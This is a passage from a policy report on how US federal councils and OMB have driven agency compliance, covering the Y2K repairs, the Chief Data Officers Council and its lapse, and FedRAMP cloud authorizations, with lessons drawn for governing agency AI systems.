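Most of the pressure on agencies came from OMB and Congress, and it began before the council existed.

OMB's quarterly reports sorted the 24 largest agencies into three tiers. Tier 1 agencies had shown too little evidence of progress, Tier 2 agencies had made progress but still concerned OMB, and Tier 3 agencies were making satisfactory progress. OMB sent the reports to Congress and published them, so each agency's tier was public.

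In September 1997 OMB backed the rankings with a threat, telling three agencies that it would presume against funding any fiscal 1999 technology request not directly related to Y2K, according to Nextgov's *Feds signal deepening Y2K crisis (Part 1)* (1997). Administration officials told Route Fifty that no agency was likely to lose much money. The Agriculture Department took the threat seriously anyway. Its CIO warned bureau chiefs that the department could not afford two years of limits on its technology spending. Around the same time, the secretary barred technology purchases over $25,000, except for emergency or Y2K purchases that the CIO approved.

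The threat was also well designed because OMB would still pay for Y2K repairs, so a slow agency had the means to comply and stood to lose only the other projects it wanted. In a June 1999 statement to congressional committees, posted on the White House website, the OMB director said that agencies were delaying other technology projects until they finished the Y2K work, and that OMB had managed this through the budget.

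OMB also set a common deadline. In its report on the agencies' November 1997 figures, it moved the date by which repaired systems had to be in use from November 1999 to March 1999, which left nine months to find mistakes. Agencies had to report any critical system that fell more than two months behind schedule, and prepare a backup plan if it stayed behind for two quarters in a row.

Horn's subcommittee had begun grading agencies in 1996. It gave the government an F in May 1998 and a D that September, according to Route Fifty's *Is 2000 a budget victim?* (1998). The government got a B+ on the last report card. In 1997 the subcommittee failed NASA for not finishing its assessment, although the agency had done 96 percent of it, and subcommittee staff acknowledged that the grading was subjective. But the Energy Department later reported that the grades got senior managers' attention. A House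 committee used the same method for the FITARA scorecard 16 years after Horn's last report card.

From June 1998 OMB required monthly reports from the agencies in its lower two tiers, and Koskinen began attending the monthly senior meetings on Y2K at the Tier 1 departments. Vice President Gore met the heads of those departments in September.

In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, $2.25 billion for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for Defense. OMB reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury said it could not have fixed some of its critical systems in time without this money and the freedom to move its own funds around.

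The response to GAO's recommendations shows how much Koskinen, the new council's chair, relied on OMB. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) asked the chair to set government-wide priorities and name a lead agency for each. OMB did this in a March 1999 memorandum covering 42 programs, such as food stamps and Medicare. GAO also asked the chair to ensure that the CIO Council's Y2K subcommittees had "enforcement mechanisms". The working groups reported their activities to OMB, and GAO marked the recommendation as carried out.

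### Did agencies meet the standard?

Agencies reported to OMB the share of their "mission-critical" systems, the ones their core work depended on, that could handle the new date:

| Date | Share compliant | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | First figures in OMB's reports |
| August 1997 | 19% | OMB ranks agencies for the first time |
| November 1997 | 27% | In response, OMB moves the deadline up to March 1999 |
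| February 1998 | 35% | Clinton creates the council |
| May 1998 | 40% | OMB decides to require monthly reports |
| August 1998 | 50% | Koskinen attends meetings at Tier 1 departments |
| November 1998 | 61% | Emergency money becomes available |
| February 1999 | 79% | Three agencies remain in Tier 1 |
| May 1999 | 93% | 13 of the 24 agencies have met the March deadline |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | Eight systems remain unfinished |

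The November 1998 and February 1999 figures come from Route Fifty's *10 to miss Y2K deadline* (1999), and the May 1999 figures come from OMB's *9th Quarterly Report* (1999).

The percentages slightly overstate the agencies' progress, because OMB let each agency decide which of its systems were critical, and an agency could raise its score by taking a troublesome system off the list. The number of critical systems fell from 8,589 in November 1997 to 6,175 two years later. But the number of compliant systems rose from about 1,600 to 6,167, an increase that removing systems from the list cannot explain. By the end, agencies had also finished work on more than 97 percent of their less important systems, according to OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999), so a system that dropped off the critical list usually got fixed too.

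Inspectors general and outside contractors checked the agencies' work and found that some systems the agencies had counted as ready were not. The Defense Department's auditors alone wrote more than 200 reports.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes failures at the changeover. A ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites failed, and the Defense Department did not fully restore it until January 3. A system that warns air traffic controllers of dangerous winds stopped at eight sites for about two hours. Most other errors that federal agencies reported were minor.

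The council's contribution is harder to establish. Compliance rose 14 points in the nine months before Clinton created it and 44 points in the year after, but some acceleration would have happened anyway. The date was getting closer, emergency money arrived partway through that year, and OMB had already noticed that many agencies planned to finish a large number of systems just before their deadlines.

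OMB's tier figures allow a rough test of whether Koskinen's personal attention sped up compliance. In the summer of 1998 both lower tiers had to report monthly, but he attended meetings only at Tier 1 departments. Between May and August compliance rose 11 points in each group, from 31 to 42 percent in Tier 1 and from 45 to 56 percent in Tier 2. His visits therefore had no visible effect beyond that of the monthly reports. Three months is a short time to repair large systems, though, and the State Department moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1 during that period, so the May and August figures don't cover the same departments in each tier.

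### Was the standard needed?

The 99.9 percent figure doesn't show whether the repairs were worth making, since agencies could have fully met a standard that was stricter than necessary. The federal government estimated that it would spend $8.38 billion on its own systems, three times the $2.8 billion that agencies had expected in mid-1997.

On New Year's Day 2000, people began calling the effort an overreaction. Their best evidence was that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less, by most accounts, and also had few serious failures. The critics argued that those countries should have suffered if unrepaired computers were as dangerous as officials had claimed.

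Defenders reply that countries that started late still benefited from the repairs, because manufacturers that had fixed their products for American customers could sell the fixed versions everywhere. According to GAO, the Senate committee on the problem concluded that late starters, both companies and countries, had gained enormously from the experience that others shared. Koskinen had also helped bring officials from more than 170 countries to a United Nations meeting in June 1999. Some countries that spent less also depended less on computers. This is a good reply to the claim that the fault was harmless, but it also suggests that a government could have spent less by waiting, if others went first.

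Koskinen's own reply, written in 2020, was that nobody he knew who had worked on the problem at a bank, power company or phone company thought the effort was wasted. That reply is weaker, because people who have spent years on a repair are likely to believe it was necessary.

Systems that nobody repaired provide better evidence. By mid-February 2000, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 submitters. Medicare officials traced most of these claims to hospitals, doctors and other providers that had not upgraded their systems. So the fault was real and had the effect programmers had predicted. Medicare sent the invalid claims back, and a few hundred offices could correct them by hand. The same fault in the system that pays all the claims would have been much harder to work around.

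Fears about elevators, heating and security systems seem to have been exaggerated, and federal officials learned this before 2000. By May 1998 the government had collected information on more than 6,000 building products, and only 5 percent had the Year 2000 fault. In some of those, the fault would have caused a nuisance, such as a wrong date on a printed report. A year later the CIO Council's subcommittee on buildings concluded that nearly all federal buildings faced little or no risk.

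The repairs to the big payment and benefit systems were probably necessary. Checking every building probably prevented little, but nobody could have known that without some checking. How much the government needed to spend will remain a matter of judgment, because no one can rerun the changeover with the old code in place.

### GAO's lessons and how far they carry over

In its September 2000 review of the effort, GAO credited persistent oversight by both parties in Congress, central leadership, partnerships with states and industry, open communication, and special arrangements for staff and money. It called the council's role "essential" and valued having a chair who could give one problem full-time attention. GAO wanted Congress to consider creating a chief information officer for the whole government who could give the same attention to technology in general.

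GAO drew much of the review from people who had done the work, which weakens it as evidence. Koskinen and the council's executive director were among the 22 participants at GAO's meeting on lessons learned. Only nine of the 24 agencies supplied formal lessons, and GAO did not check whether those were valid. The review is good evidence of which methods agencies found useful, but weaker evidence of which methods they could have done without.

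OMB opposed the new post that GAO proposed and questioned whether the lesson of Y2K applied more widely. It told GAO that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, which made it much simpler than computer security, where the threats keep changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but thought that strong central leadership would still help with other problems. In 2002 Congress created the OMB post now known as the Federal CIO. GAO considered its proposal substantially carried out, although the official works inside OMB, as OMB had preferred.

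OMB's point applies more strongly to AI. If the benefits agency in the earlier example hasn't tested its claims software, there is no known date when something will go wrong. OMB can set a deadline for testing, but it can also extend it, whereas the January 1, 2000 deadline was fixed.

Testing AI is also harder. To check for the Y2K fault, a technician could set a computer's clock forward and see whether the program still worked, and once every critical system had passed, the job was nearly done. The claims software might do well on a thousand old claims but badly on new ones, and the vendor might change the model the following month.

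Officials also agreed on their goals in 1999, such as making sure benefit checks went out. Officials today may reasonably disagree about how many honest people the claims software should be allowed to wrongly flag, or whether to use it at all. An agency that skipped its Y2K repairs would have been publicly embarrassed within days. When the claims software makes a mistake, most of the harm falls on the person whose payment is late, and the agency may never hear about it.

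Computer security offers a partial test of OMB's argument. In the same September 2000 review, GAO wrote that the 24 largest agencies had significant security weaknesses, nine months after agencies had reported near-perfect Y2K compliance. These were largely the same agencies, with the same CIOs and the same OMB. But security was a harder problem, and it also had no leader like Koskinen, no common deadline and no comparable emergency fund. GAO could therefore read the result as a case for more leadership, and OMB could read it as proof that leadership would not be enough.

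Listing agencies' systems is one part of the Y2K work that should transfer to AI more easily. According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems until the Y2K repairs forced agencies to make one. Agencies' lists of their AI systems were still incomplete when GAO examined them in 2023.

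## The Chief Data Officers Council and its expiry date

In January 2019 the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, known as the Evidence Act, required agencies to draw up another kind of list, an inventory of all the data they hold. Congress wanted agencies to base more of their decisions on data and research. The act also required each agency to appoint a chief data officer (CDO) and created a council for these officials, much like the CIO Council. Congress made the CDO posts permanent but gave the council an expiry date.

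### Members, money and duties

By October 2022 the council had CDOs from 82 agencies, according to GAO's *Chief Data Officer Council* (2022), whereas the CIO Council had started with 28. Its members come from small agencies and independent regulators as well as the big departments. The Federal CIO and the head of the office that reviews draft regulations, both OMB officials, also have seats. Ex officio members represent related groups, such as privacy officers and program evaluators.

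The CDOs hold an election and recommend a candidate for chair, and the OMB director then chooses the chair from among the members. The chair is therefore an agency data officer, whereas a senior OMB official chairs the CIO Council. Kirsten Dalboe, the chair in 2026, is the CDO of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and has no say over any other agency's budget.

The CDO Council's 2025 charter gives each CDO one vote and sets no minimum attendance, so any number of members can make decisions at a properly announced meeting. This suggests that little depends on the votes, which do not bind the 82 agencies and concern matters such as which working groups to create.

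The council has little funding. In 2022 it shared GSA's support staff with nine other councils. *From Card Catalogs to AI* (Kim and Marcum, 2026) points out that Congress has never specifically appropriated money for the open data part of the Evidence Act, the part that created the council.

Congress gave the council five duties. It was to establish government-wide best practices for handling data, encourage agencies to sign data-sharing agreements, find ways to improve the evidence agencies produce for policymaking, consult the public about access to federal data, and evaluate new technology. Establishing best practices is the strongest of these duties, but agencies can decline to follow the practices.

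The council does much of its work through working groups. It first met in January 2020, and by late 2022 it had groups on data inventories, data sharing, staff skills, and ethics and equity. Its charter requires each group to have a deadline and to dissolve when it finishes. A group on COVID-19 data, for example, closed in June 2021. The council's 2026 page, *Chief Data Officers Council*, lists three newer groups, two of which prepare data for AI as part of their work.

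### What GAO measured

Congress asked GAO to report by January 2023 on whether the council had improved the use of evidence and program evaluation in the federal government. GAO began its review in November 2021. It read the council's documents, interviewed council officials, and sorted the council's actions under the five duties. It also interviewed officials at six agencies, chosen to vary in size and experience with evidence. GAO cautioned that its findings from these six could not be generalized to other agencies.

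GAO found that the council had taken at least one action on every duty, though a single action was enough to count. To consult the public, the council had held one public meeting, asked for written suggestions and set up a website. GAO also did not judge the quality of everything it counted. For instance, it noted that it had not evaluated the evidence behind the council's recommended practices for inventories.

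GAO did not answer the question Congress had asked. It wrote that it had not evaluated whether the agencies' efforts improved the use of evidence, partly because the agencies were still carrying out many of them. It did give an example, for each duty, of an agency action that "built on, or reflected" something the council had done. The dates in those examples are revealing:

| Council's duty | What the council did | What an agency did |
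|---|---|---|
| Establish best practices | Published a report on data inventories in April 2022 | Veterans Affairs had been building a new inventory since October 2021 |
| Encourage data sharing | Recommended standard templates for agreements in April 2022 | Commerce had set up a group to work on its agreements in April 2020 |
| Improve the production of evidence | Released a toolkit for training staff in June 2021 | GSA had started assessing its staff's data skills in 2020 |
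| Consult the public | Asked for suggestions in October 2021 | Energy had used public feedback to design a website it launched in January 2021 |
| Evaluate technology | Recommended dashboards of personnel data in December 2021 | The Office of Personnel Management began planning them in March 2022 |

In four of the five cases, the agency had started before the council published anything. The council may still have helped. Officials at Veterans Affairs said the council's report had informed their work, and Commerce officials shared what they had learned with the council's data-sharing group, which could pass it on to other agencies. GAO did not check whether any other agency copied Commerce.

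The dashboards are the best evidence of the council's influence, because GAO wrote that the personnel office acted in response to the council's recommendation. Ted Kaouk, the council's chair at the end of 2022, worked at that office, which may have made agreement easier.

The CDO Council wrote in its *Report to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget* (2022) that GSA had "incorporated" the council's recommendations and tools when assessing staff skills. GAO made only the weaker claim that GSA's actions were in line with the council's advice.

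GAO could have made a better measurement by repeating a survey it sent in 2020, the council's first year, to nearly 4,000 managers at the 24 large agencies. Among managers who had evidence about their programs, roughly half to two-thirds said they used it in various kinds of decisions. A second survey a few years later could have shown whether that share had risen. A rise would not have proved that the council was responsible, since the Evidence Act had also created new data and evaluation posts inside agencies, but no rise would have been a bad sign.

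The clearest change in the review was in how the council planned its own work. In June 2022 GAO told the council that it had not fully developed plans for meeting its duties and tracking its performance. By August the council had produced a plan that matched its activities to each duty and set targets.

### What happened when the law expired

Under the Evidence Act, the council was to end two years after GAO submitted its review, whatever GAO found. This kind of sunset gives Congress time to read an evaluation and decide whether the body should continue. GAO submitted its review on December 15, 2022, about a month before it was due, so the council's legal authority expired on December 15, 2024.

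The review was a poor basis for that decision because it did not measure the council's effect. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs overstated the review's findings in *Modernizing Data Practices to Improve Government Act* (2024), writing that GAO had found the council "successful in carrying out each of its core statutory missions". GAO had found only that the council had taken some action on each mission. The committee also cited a survey in which many CDOs, who are themselves members of the council, called it helpful.

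Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2024 to extend the council for seven years. The bill would have had the council advise on data governance and report on the data problems that keep agencies from adopting AI. The committee approved it seven to two, after adding that it authorized no new money and did not require agencies to follow the council's recommendations, so the council would have remained advisory.

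Representatives Summer Lee, a Democrat, and Nancy Mace, a Republican, introduced a companion bill to extend the council to 2031, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. A November 2024 amendment would have retroactively revived the council's section of the law if it had already lapsed (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Neither bill passed, according to FedScoop's *White House finalizes OPEN Government Data Act guidance, restarts CDO Council*.

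The gap lasted one month. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, OMB director Shalanda Young issued *Re-establishing the Chief Data Officer Council* (2025). She relied on the director's general legal authority over federal information and kept the council's membership, leadership and five duties.

The Trump administration left the council in place, and the sunset clause changed its legal basis more than its activities. In 2026 the council had a new charter, its chair spoke to the press on its behalf, and in August it published a long technical guide.

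The CDO Council now has a weaker legal footing because it has moved from a statute to a memorandum, whereas the CIO Council moved from an executive order to a statute. But its survival suggests that a sunset is unlikely to end a council OMB wants to keep, which is relevant to the AI council and its five-year limit.

One loss was the outside scrutiny in the Senate bill, which would have had GAO evaluate the council every two years for six years. In its memorandum, OMB asked the council for an implementation plan and a revised charter but did not provide for an outside evaluation.

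### A schema that agencies had to adopt

The council's most concrete product is a schema, a standard format for describing a dataset. Each entry includes details such as the dataset's title, contents and location, who may use it, and whether the agency can release it. If all agencies use the same fields, Data.gov, the government's public data catalog, can combine their inventories so that people can search them together. Agencies had used an earlier version since 2014, but it did not meet all the requirements of the Evidence Act.

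The council worked with a committee of government statisticians on a replacement, DCAT-US 3.0, which adapted an international standard for data catalogs to federal needs. In September 2024, Dabolt and Ratcliff (2024) announced in *CDOC Completion of the Building Trust and FAIRness Into The Process* that the team had sent its final recommendations to OMB, which was reviewing them for adoption. Agencies did not have to use the new standard at that stage.

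OMB changed that on the same day it revived the council. In *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), it told agencies that their inventories "must conform" to the schema it had approved, DCAT-US 3.0. Agencies had until September 30, 2026 to list all their data in the new format and publish the result. OMB had shared a draft of the guidance with the council in September 2020, and it blamed the long delay in issuing it on the pandemic and the change of administration.

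The schema is the strongest evidence of the council's influence, because its members' technical work became a rule for every agency. The council probably influenced only the rule's content, since OMB would have needed a new format for the inventories anyway and could have adapted the international standard without the council.

OMB's memorandum also gave the council and a similar council of statistical officials 180 days, until mid-July 2025, to update the schema. GSA published the official version on May 1, 2026, after working with OMB and one of the CDO Council's groups, according to the council's *DCAT-US Schema 3.0 Is Published!* That was more than nine months late and left agencies five months to adopt the schema.

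In August a team from the council, GSA and other agencies produced the *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema Implementation Guide* (2026) to help agencies implement the schema. The guide states that it is "not a legally binding document" and that agencies' obligations come from the Evidence Act and OMB's memorandum. Agencies therefore have to use the schema but don't have to follow the guide, although the council helped write both.

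Enforcement is weak. OMB's table of deadlines named who was responsible for each task but set no consequence for missing a deadline. Data.gov checks only that each submission has the mandatory fields in the right format, so an agency could pass with an inventory that left out half its data. The Data.gov team warned that passing this check does not guarantee compliance with OMB's memorandum.

In FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026), Dalboe said that listing every dataset by September 30 would "probably be very difficult" for agencies and recommended working in phases. Kim and Marcum had reached a similar view in July, citing staff cuts and the late publication of the schema, but reported that the departments of State, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services had already begun.

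Agencies were also short of people to do the work. In the CDO Council's 2025 member survey, which 29 agencies answered, temporary appointees held 22 percent of the CDO posts. The tools were late too. According to the *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan* (2026), GSA was still adapting one of its own inventory systems to the new schema in November 2026 and expected to finish that winter.

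OMB required every agency to include an open data plan in its information strategy by mid-July 2025. The most recent outside check, *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Ma, 2026), found current plans at six of the 24 large agencies as of October 27, 2026. It did not assess the inventories, so an agency without a current plan may still have converted its data to the new format.

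## The FedRAMP Joint Authorization Board, 2011 to 2024

The Joint Authorization Board, made up of the CIOs of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, ruled on whether individual cloud services were secure enough for federal use. A cloud service is software or computing power that a company runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. The CDO Council, by contrast, helped write a format for data inventories but never had to decide whether a particular inventory was good enough.

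The board governed the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB created by memorandum in December 2011 and GSA manages. Federal law holds each agency responsible for the security of its information, even when a contractor stores it. Before an agency uses a system, one of its officials has to sign an authorization to operate, accepting the risk on the agency's behalf. Without FedRAMP, 20 agencies that wanted the same email service would each have to investigate it. Under FedRAMP, one assessor tests the service, and every agency that wants it can read the results before signing. OMB told agencies to authorize their cloud services this way by June 2014, except for private clouds that serve a single organization inside federal buildings.

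### How a service got approved

Suppose the company that sold claims software to the benefits agency in the earlier example ran the software on its own servers and wanted the board's approval. *Get Authorized*, FedRAMP's 2020 guide for companies, describes what the company would have had to do.

A company seeking the board's authorization first submitted a business case. FedRAMP's program office at GSA, the CIO Council and the board aimed to choose 12 companies a year. The only mandatory criterion was demand from a wide variety of agencies, so claims-processing software that only a few benefits agencies wanted would probably have lost out to an email or storage service.

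A company that won a place had 60 days to show it was ready. It hired an independent assessor that FedRAMP had accredited under the board's criteria, and the program office reviewed the assessor's report. The company then wrote a security plan covering each of its protective measures, such as encryption and login rules. The assessor tested those measures and reported the weaknesses, and the company set out how and when it would fix them.

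The board then met to decide whether to proceed. If it chose to, reviewers for the three departments studied the documents in depth and sent questions, while the company submitted monthly security scans. Once the company had addressed the reviewers' comments, the board could issue a provisional authorization.

The approval was provisional because the board could not accept a risk on another agency's behalf. It meant only that three departments had examined the service and approved it. The benefits agency would still have had to read the documents, check the measures it was responsible for, and sign its own authorization.

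Companies could also skip the board and find a single agency to sponsor them. The security requirements were the same, but the sponsor's officials reviewed the service and signed the authorization. The program office then checked the documents and listed the service as authorized so that other agencies could reuse the sponsor's work.

### Power over vendors

The board's approval was valuable to companies because agencies trusted it. In a 2018 survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 21 of 23 agencies said that relying on the board's authorizations saved them effort. A company with that approval could sell to many agencies without starting the authorization process over for each one.

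Companies changed their products to meet FedRAMP's requirements. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that eight cloud companies described the changes as costly and slow. Two had to change how they encrypted data, and four had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate federal version of their service. In a review of its 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that nearly every service it had authorized in the previous two years was a version for government customers. This evidence of influence on private firms is clearer than the evidence for any council discussed so far.

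The board deserves only part of the credit. It set the basic security requirements for both routes to authorization, but it drew on NIST standards that agencies would have had to apply anyway. Its power to exclude a company was also limited, because a company it turned down could look for an agency to sponsor it.

### Agencies that went their own way

The board had no comparable power over agencies. Any agency could ask a company for more than the board had required. Some officials told GAO that inconsistent FedRAMP documents had forced their agencies to do extra work.

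Agencies also used services that had never been through FedRAMP, although OMB prohibited it. In GAO's 2018 survey, 15 of the 24 large agencies reported doing so. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Officials from two agencies said that no authorized service met their needs. Officials from another said that FedRAMP was too expensive for companies without enough federal customers. Officials at one agency had signed their own authorization because the company was still going through the process.

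GAO recommended that OMB monitor agencies and enforce the rule. An OMB lawyer replied that OMB had no mechanism for enforcing its FedRAMP guidance. That claim is hard to reconcile with OMB's power over technology budgets, which it had threatened to use over Y2K. GAO kept the recommendation but reworded it to say that OMB should hold agencies accountable.

OMB began asking agencies for quarterly reports on their cloud services in fiscal 2023. Nine agencies reported using unauthorized services that autumn, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP and had a seat on the board. Veterans Affairs and the Treasury were not among the nine, though both told GAO they had used such services. The reports and the statements to GAO may cover different periods, but GAO also found that OMB had not made sure the reports were complete and accurate.

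Agencies that used authorized services often did not complete their own part of the security work. GAO examined ten systems at four agencies and found complete summaries of the agency's own security tests for only three. For seven of the ten, the FedRAMP program office had not received the letter showing that the agency used the cloud service. Without those letters, the office may be slow to warn an agency that the company providing the service has had a security breach.

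### What authorization cost

Even so, use of FedRAMP grew quickly. Authorizations by the large agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. These figures count each agency's use of a service separately. FedRAMP listed 300 authorized services in April 2023, so on average about five large agencies had authorized each one.

Over the first two of those years, agencies' authorizations based on the board's approvals doubled from 155 to 317, while those based on a single agency's approval rose from 235 to 609. The board's share fell from 40 percent to 34 percent. That share was still large for a body that took on about 12 companies a year, which suggests the board was choosing services that many agencies wanted.

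GAO asked six agencies what it had cost to sponsor services between 2020 and 2022. The Labor Department had kept no records, and the others gave estimates:

| Sponsoring agency | Services with estimates | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services | 18 | $69,000 on average for 16, and $16,000 for two |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
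| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |

Companies' estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Both sets of figures are rough. Some companies counted only the assessor's fee, while others included the cost of staff and of rebuilding their systems. The agencies' methods varied too, and OMB had never told them which costs to track.

The table also shows why companies struggled to find sponsors. The first agency to approve a service pays for the full review, and later agencies save much of that cost. Four companies told GAO that agencies were interested in their products but did not want to sponsor them. An industry group complained in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

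The board was one answer to this problem because its three departments reviewed companies for all agencies. But it could handle only a few companies a year, and a company that neither the board nor a sponsor would take on could not get authorized.

### How long it took

Early approvals took up to 24 months. In June 2017, a year after FedRAMP introduced a faster process, a program official said approval took about four months, according to Nextgov's *FedRAMP trimming approval time, officials say* (2017). A compliance firm estimated six months. In 2020 the board's goal was still six months, according to *Reforming FedRAMP*, a report by the think tank ITIF.

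GSA's *FedRAMP ATO Process*, an internal guide, gave 8 to 12 months as typical for all FedRAMP work and called the board's route the "more difficult" of the two routes. These estimates probably measure from different starting points, and none of them includes the time a company spent waiting for the board to select it.

By late 2024 the delays were worse than in 2017. FedRAMP's final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. One company told GAO that after it submitted its documents, the board went several months without answering its requests for an update.

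### The 2022 law and the new Board

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022 through the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which replaced the Joint Authorization Board with the FedRAMP Board. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a July 2024 memorandum by OMB director Young (2024), set out how the new system would work.

The act addressed the old board's lack of power over agencies by requiring them to presume that a FedRAMP-authorized service's security assessment is adequate for systems at the same level of risk or below. An agency can depart from this presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for stronger security or finding the documents substantially deficient. If it then does further authorization work, it must record its reasons and inform FedRAMP. This is close to a comply-or-explain rule, and the agency head still has the final say on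 the agency's own security.

The new Board has up to seven members, including at least one each from GSA, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. It sets the requirements for authorizations, but Young did not expect it to approve individual services. The FedRAMP director, a GSA official, can now sign authorizations for services that have no sponsor. The memorandum also requires the Board to have a procedure for making final decisions without unanimous support.

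The council now sets the standard, and a lead agency, GSA, applies it to individual companies. A single agency can still sponsor a service, and groups of agencies can review one together.

By October 2024, the old board had been shut for nearly a year, and the program had no working replacement for the board's authorization route. Representative Mace, who also sponsored the House bill to extend the CDO Council, complained that the administration had closed one path before opening another and had stranded companies that had already invested in the first.

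### The redesign of 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP entered fiscal 2025 with nearly 90 services waiting for authorization and a plan to finish only 50 that year. Its budget was also smaller because its pandemic relief money had run out. In December 2024 the program assigned almost all of its staff to the backlog. With the new Board's permission, reviewers also began checking that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risks, instead of trying to remove every risk themselves.

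The backlog shrank quickly. FedRAMP had averaged fewer than 50 authorizations a year over the previous five years, according to its July 2025 progress report (FedRAMP, 2025). In fiscal 2025 it completed 131 under its existing process, and the time for final reviews fell to less than 30 days.

The program then began to replace the process itself with a new version, FedRAMP 20x, in which companies supply much of their security evidence through automated checks instead of long documents. FedRAMP had expected to open 20x to the public by the end of March 2026 but did not finalize the rules until June (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). It plans to retire the old process by the middle of fiscal 2027 for all but the most sensitive systems, and by the end of that fiscal year for those.

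AI services got priority in both the 2024 and 2025 plans. *Summer Heat Ramping Up*, a law firm's summary (Bourne and Alvarado 2024), reports that FedRAMP released its final framework for moving emerging technology up the queue in June 2024. FedRAMP's first goal for fiscal 2026 included getting critical AI services into use across the government. *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, an article by Knox Systems, a company in the FedRAMP business, describes a 60-day path for chatbots and similar services that meet six conditions, including evidence of federal demand. Knox says priority moves a company up the queue but doesn't reduce its security obligations.

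In November 2026, the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full 20x process at roughly the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). That level covers services where a breach could do serious harm, and it accounted for three-quarters of large agencies' FedRAMP use in 2023.

FedRAMP assesses whether a company protects the government's data, so certified AI claims software could still flag the wrong people. The 2024 memorandum also says that companies should generally be able to change an authorized service without asking first, and FedRAMP is moving toward a system of notices to agencies about such changes. If the vendor replaced the model behind the claims software, the benefits agency might learn of the change but could not assume FedRAMP had approved it.

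Agencies still decide how much weight to give FedRAMP when they buy cloud services. In July 2026, a Veterans Affairs official issued a memo clarifying that cloud companies did not need an existing certification to win the department's contracts, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). OMB's 2024 memorandum lets agencies require certification up front only if enough certified companies can compete or an exception to the competition rules applies. Cloud services within the program's scope must still be authorized through FedRAMP.

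### Too few reviewers or too many signatures?

One explanation for the delays is that the government wanted a thorough review of every important service, which takes time, but never paid for enough staff. FedRAMP's guide said that the board could authorize only a limited number of services a year with its "current resources and funding". Agency officials told GAO that the board's reviews took longer than those by single agencies but seemed more detailed.

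The other explanation is that the board gave each of three departments a veto, so a doubt at any one of them could hold up a company. Each had a reason to keep asking questions, because it would share the blame for a breach if it approved an insecure service, while most of the benefit of a quick approval went to other agencies. Young's requirement that the new Board be able to decide without unanimity suggests that OMB took the problem seriously.

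The record doesn't fit either explanation well. If joint approval were slow by nature, the board could not have cut its time from up to 24 months to about four with the same three departments. A program official gave those figures at a vendor's event, so the true time may have been longer than four months, but the compliance firm's estimate of six months would still be a large improvement. The 2024 backlog is stronger evidence against blaming the veto. It consisted largely of services that a single agency had already approved and FedRAMP's program office had yet to check, so the three CIOs were not holding them up.

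A shortage of staff cannot be the full explanation either. FedRAMP more than doubled its output in fiscal 2025 with less money and with nearly ten positions vacant at the end of the year. It did this by moving staff off other work and asking reviewers to accept less certainty. The level of assurance reviewers demanded seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of people reviewing or signing.

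That leaves open whether the extra assurance was worth the wait. Most of GAO's evidence on security is opinion. Eleven agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten said it had made no difference, and one said its data had become less secure. OMB objected that the survey measured perceptions. GAO did not compare breaches at services the board had approved with breaches at services single agencies had approved, which would have been a fairer test of the board's slower reviews.

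## Two security councils with legal force: national security systems and supply chains

OMB had trouble making agencies follow its FedRAMP rules, but two councils that deal with national security have had more legal force. The Committee on National Security Systems writes security rules that agencies must follow for the government's most sensitive computers. The Federal Acquisition Security Council can recommend that agencies stop buying from a particular company, and three senior officials can turn its recommendation into an order.

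### Rules for the most sensitive systems

OMB's 2025 AI memorandum does not cover national security systems. These have had their own rules since July 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The directive defines any government system that contains classified information as a national security system, even if a contractor runs it. It also includes systems used for intelligence work, codes or commanding military forces, systems that are part of a weapon, and any others that are critical to a military or intelligence mission.

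The definition depends on what a system does, so civilian departments run some of these systems too. It would cover a language model that summarized intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, but not the benefits agency's claims software in the earlier example.

Bush assigned the rule-writing to an interagency committee, later renamed the Committee on National Security Systems. An assistant secretary of defense chaired it, and its 21 voting members ranged from the State Department to the Marine Corps. The committee could adopt policies, instructions and standards, and every agency head had to ensure their agency implemented them. An agency head who ignored the committee was disobeying the president, whereas agencies can decline the CIO Council's advice. The foreword to the committee's *National Directive on Security of National Security Systems* (2004) opens by citing NSD-42, the source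 of this authority.

Bush made the secretary of defense responsible for carrying out the policy and named the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as National Manager for national security systems. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and protects the government's own, and it now helps test advanced AI models. Its director approved every standard and every type of security equipment for these systems and provided the committee's staff and offices. The director reviewed agencies' security budgets each year and could recommend changes, which the secretary of defense could pass on to agency heads and OMB.

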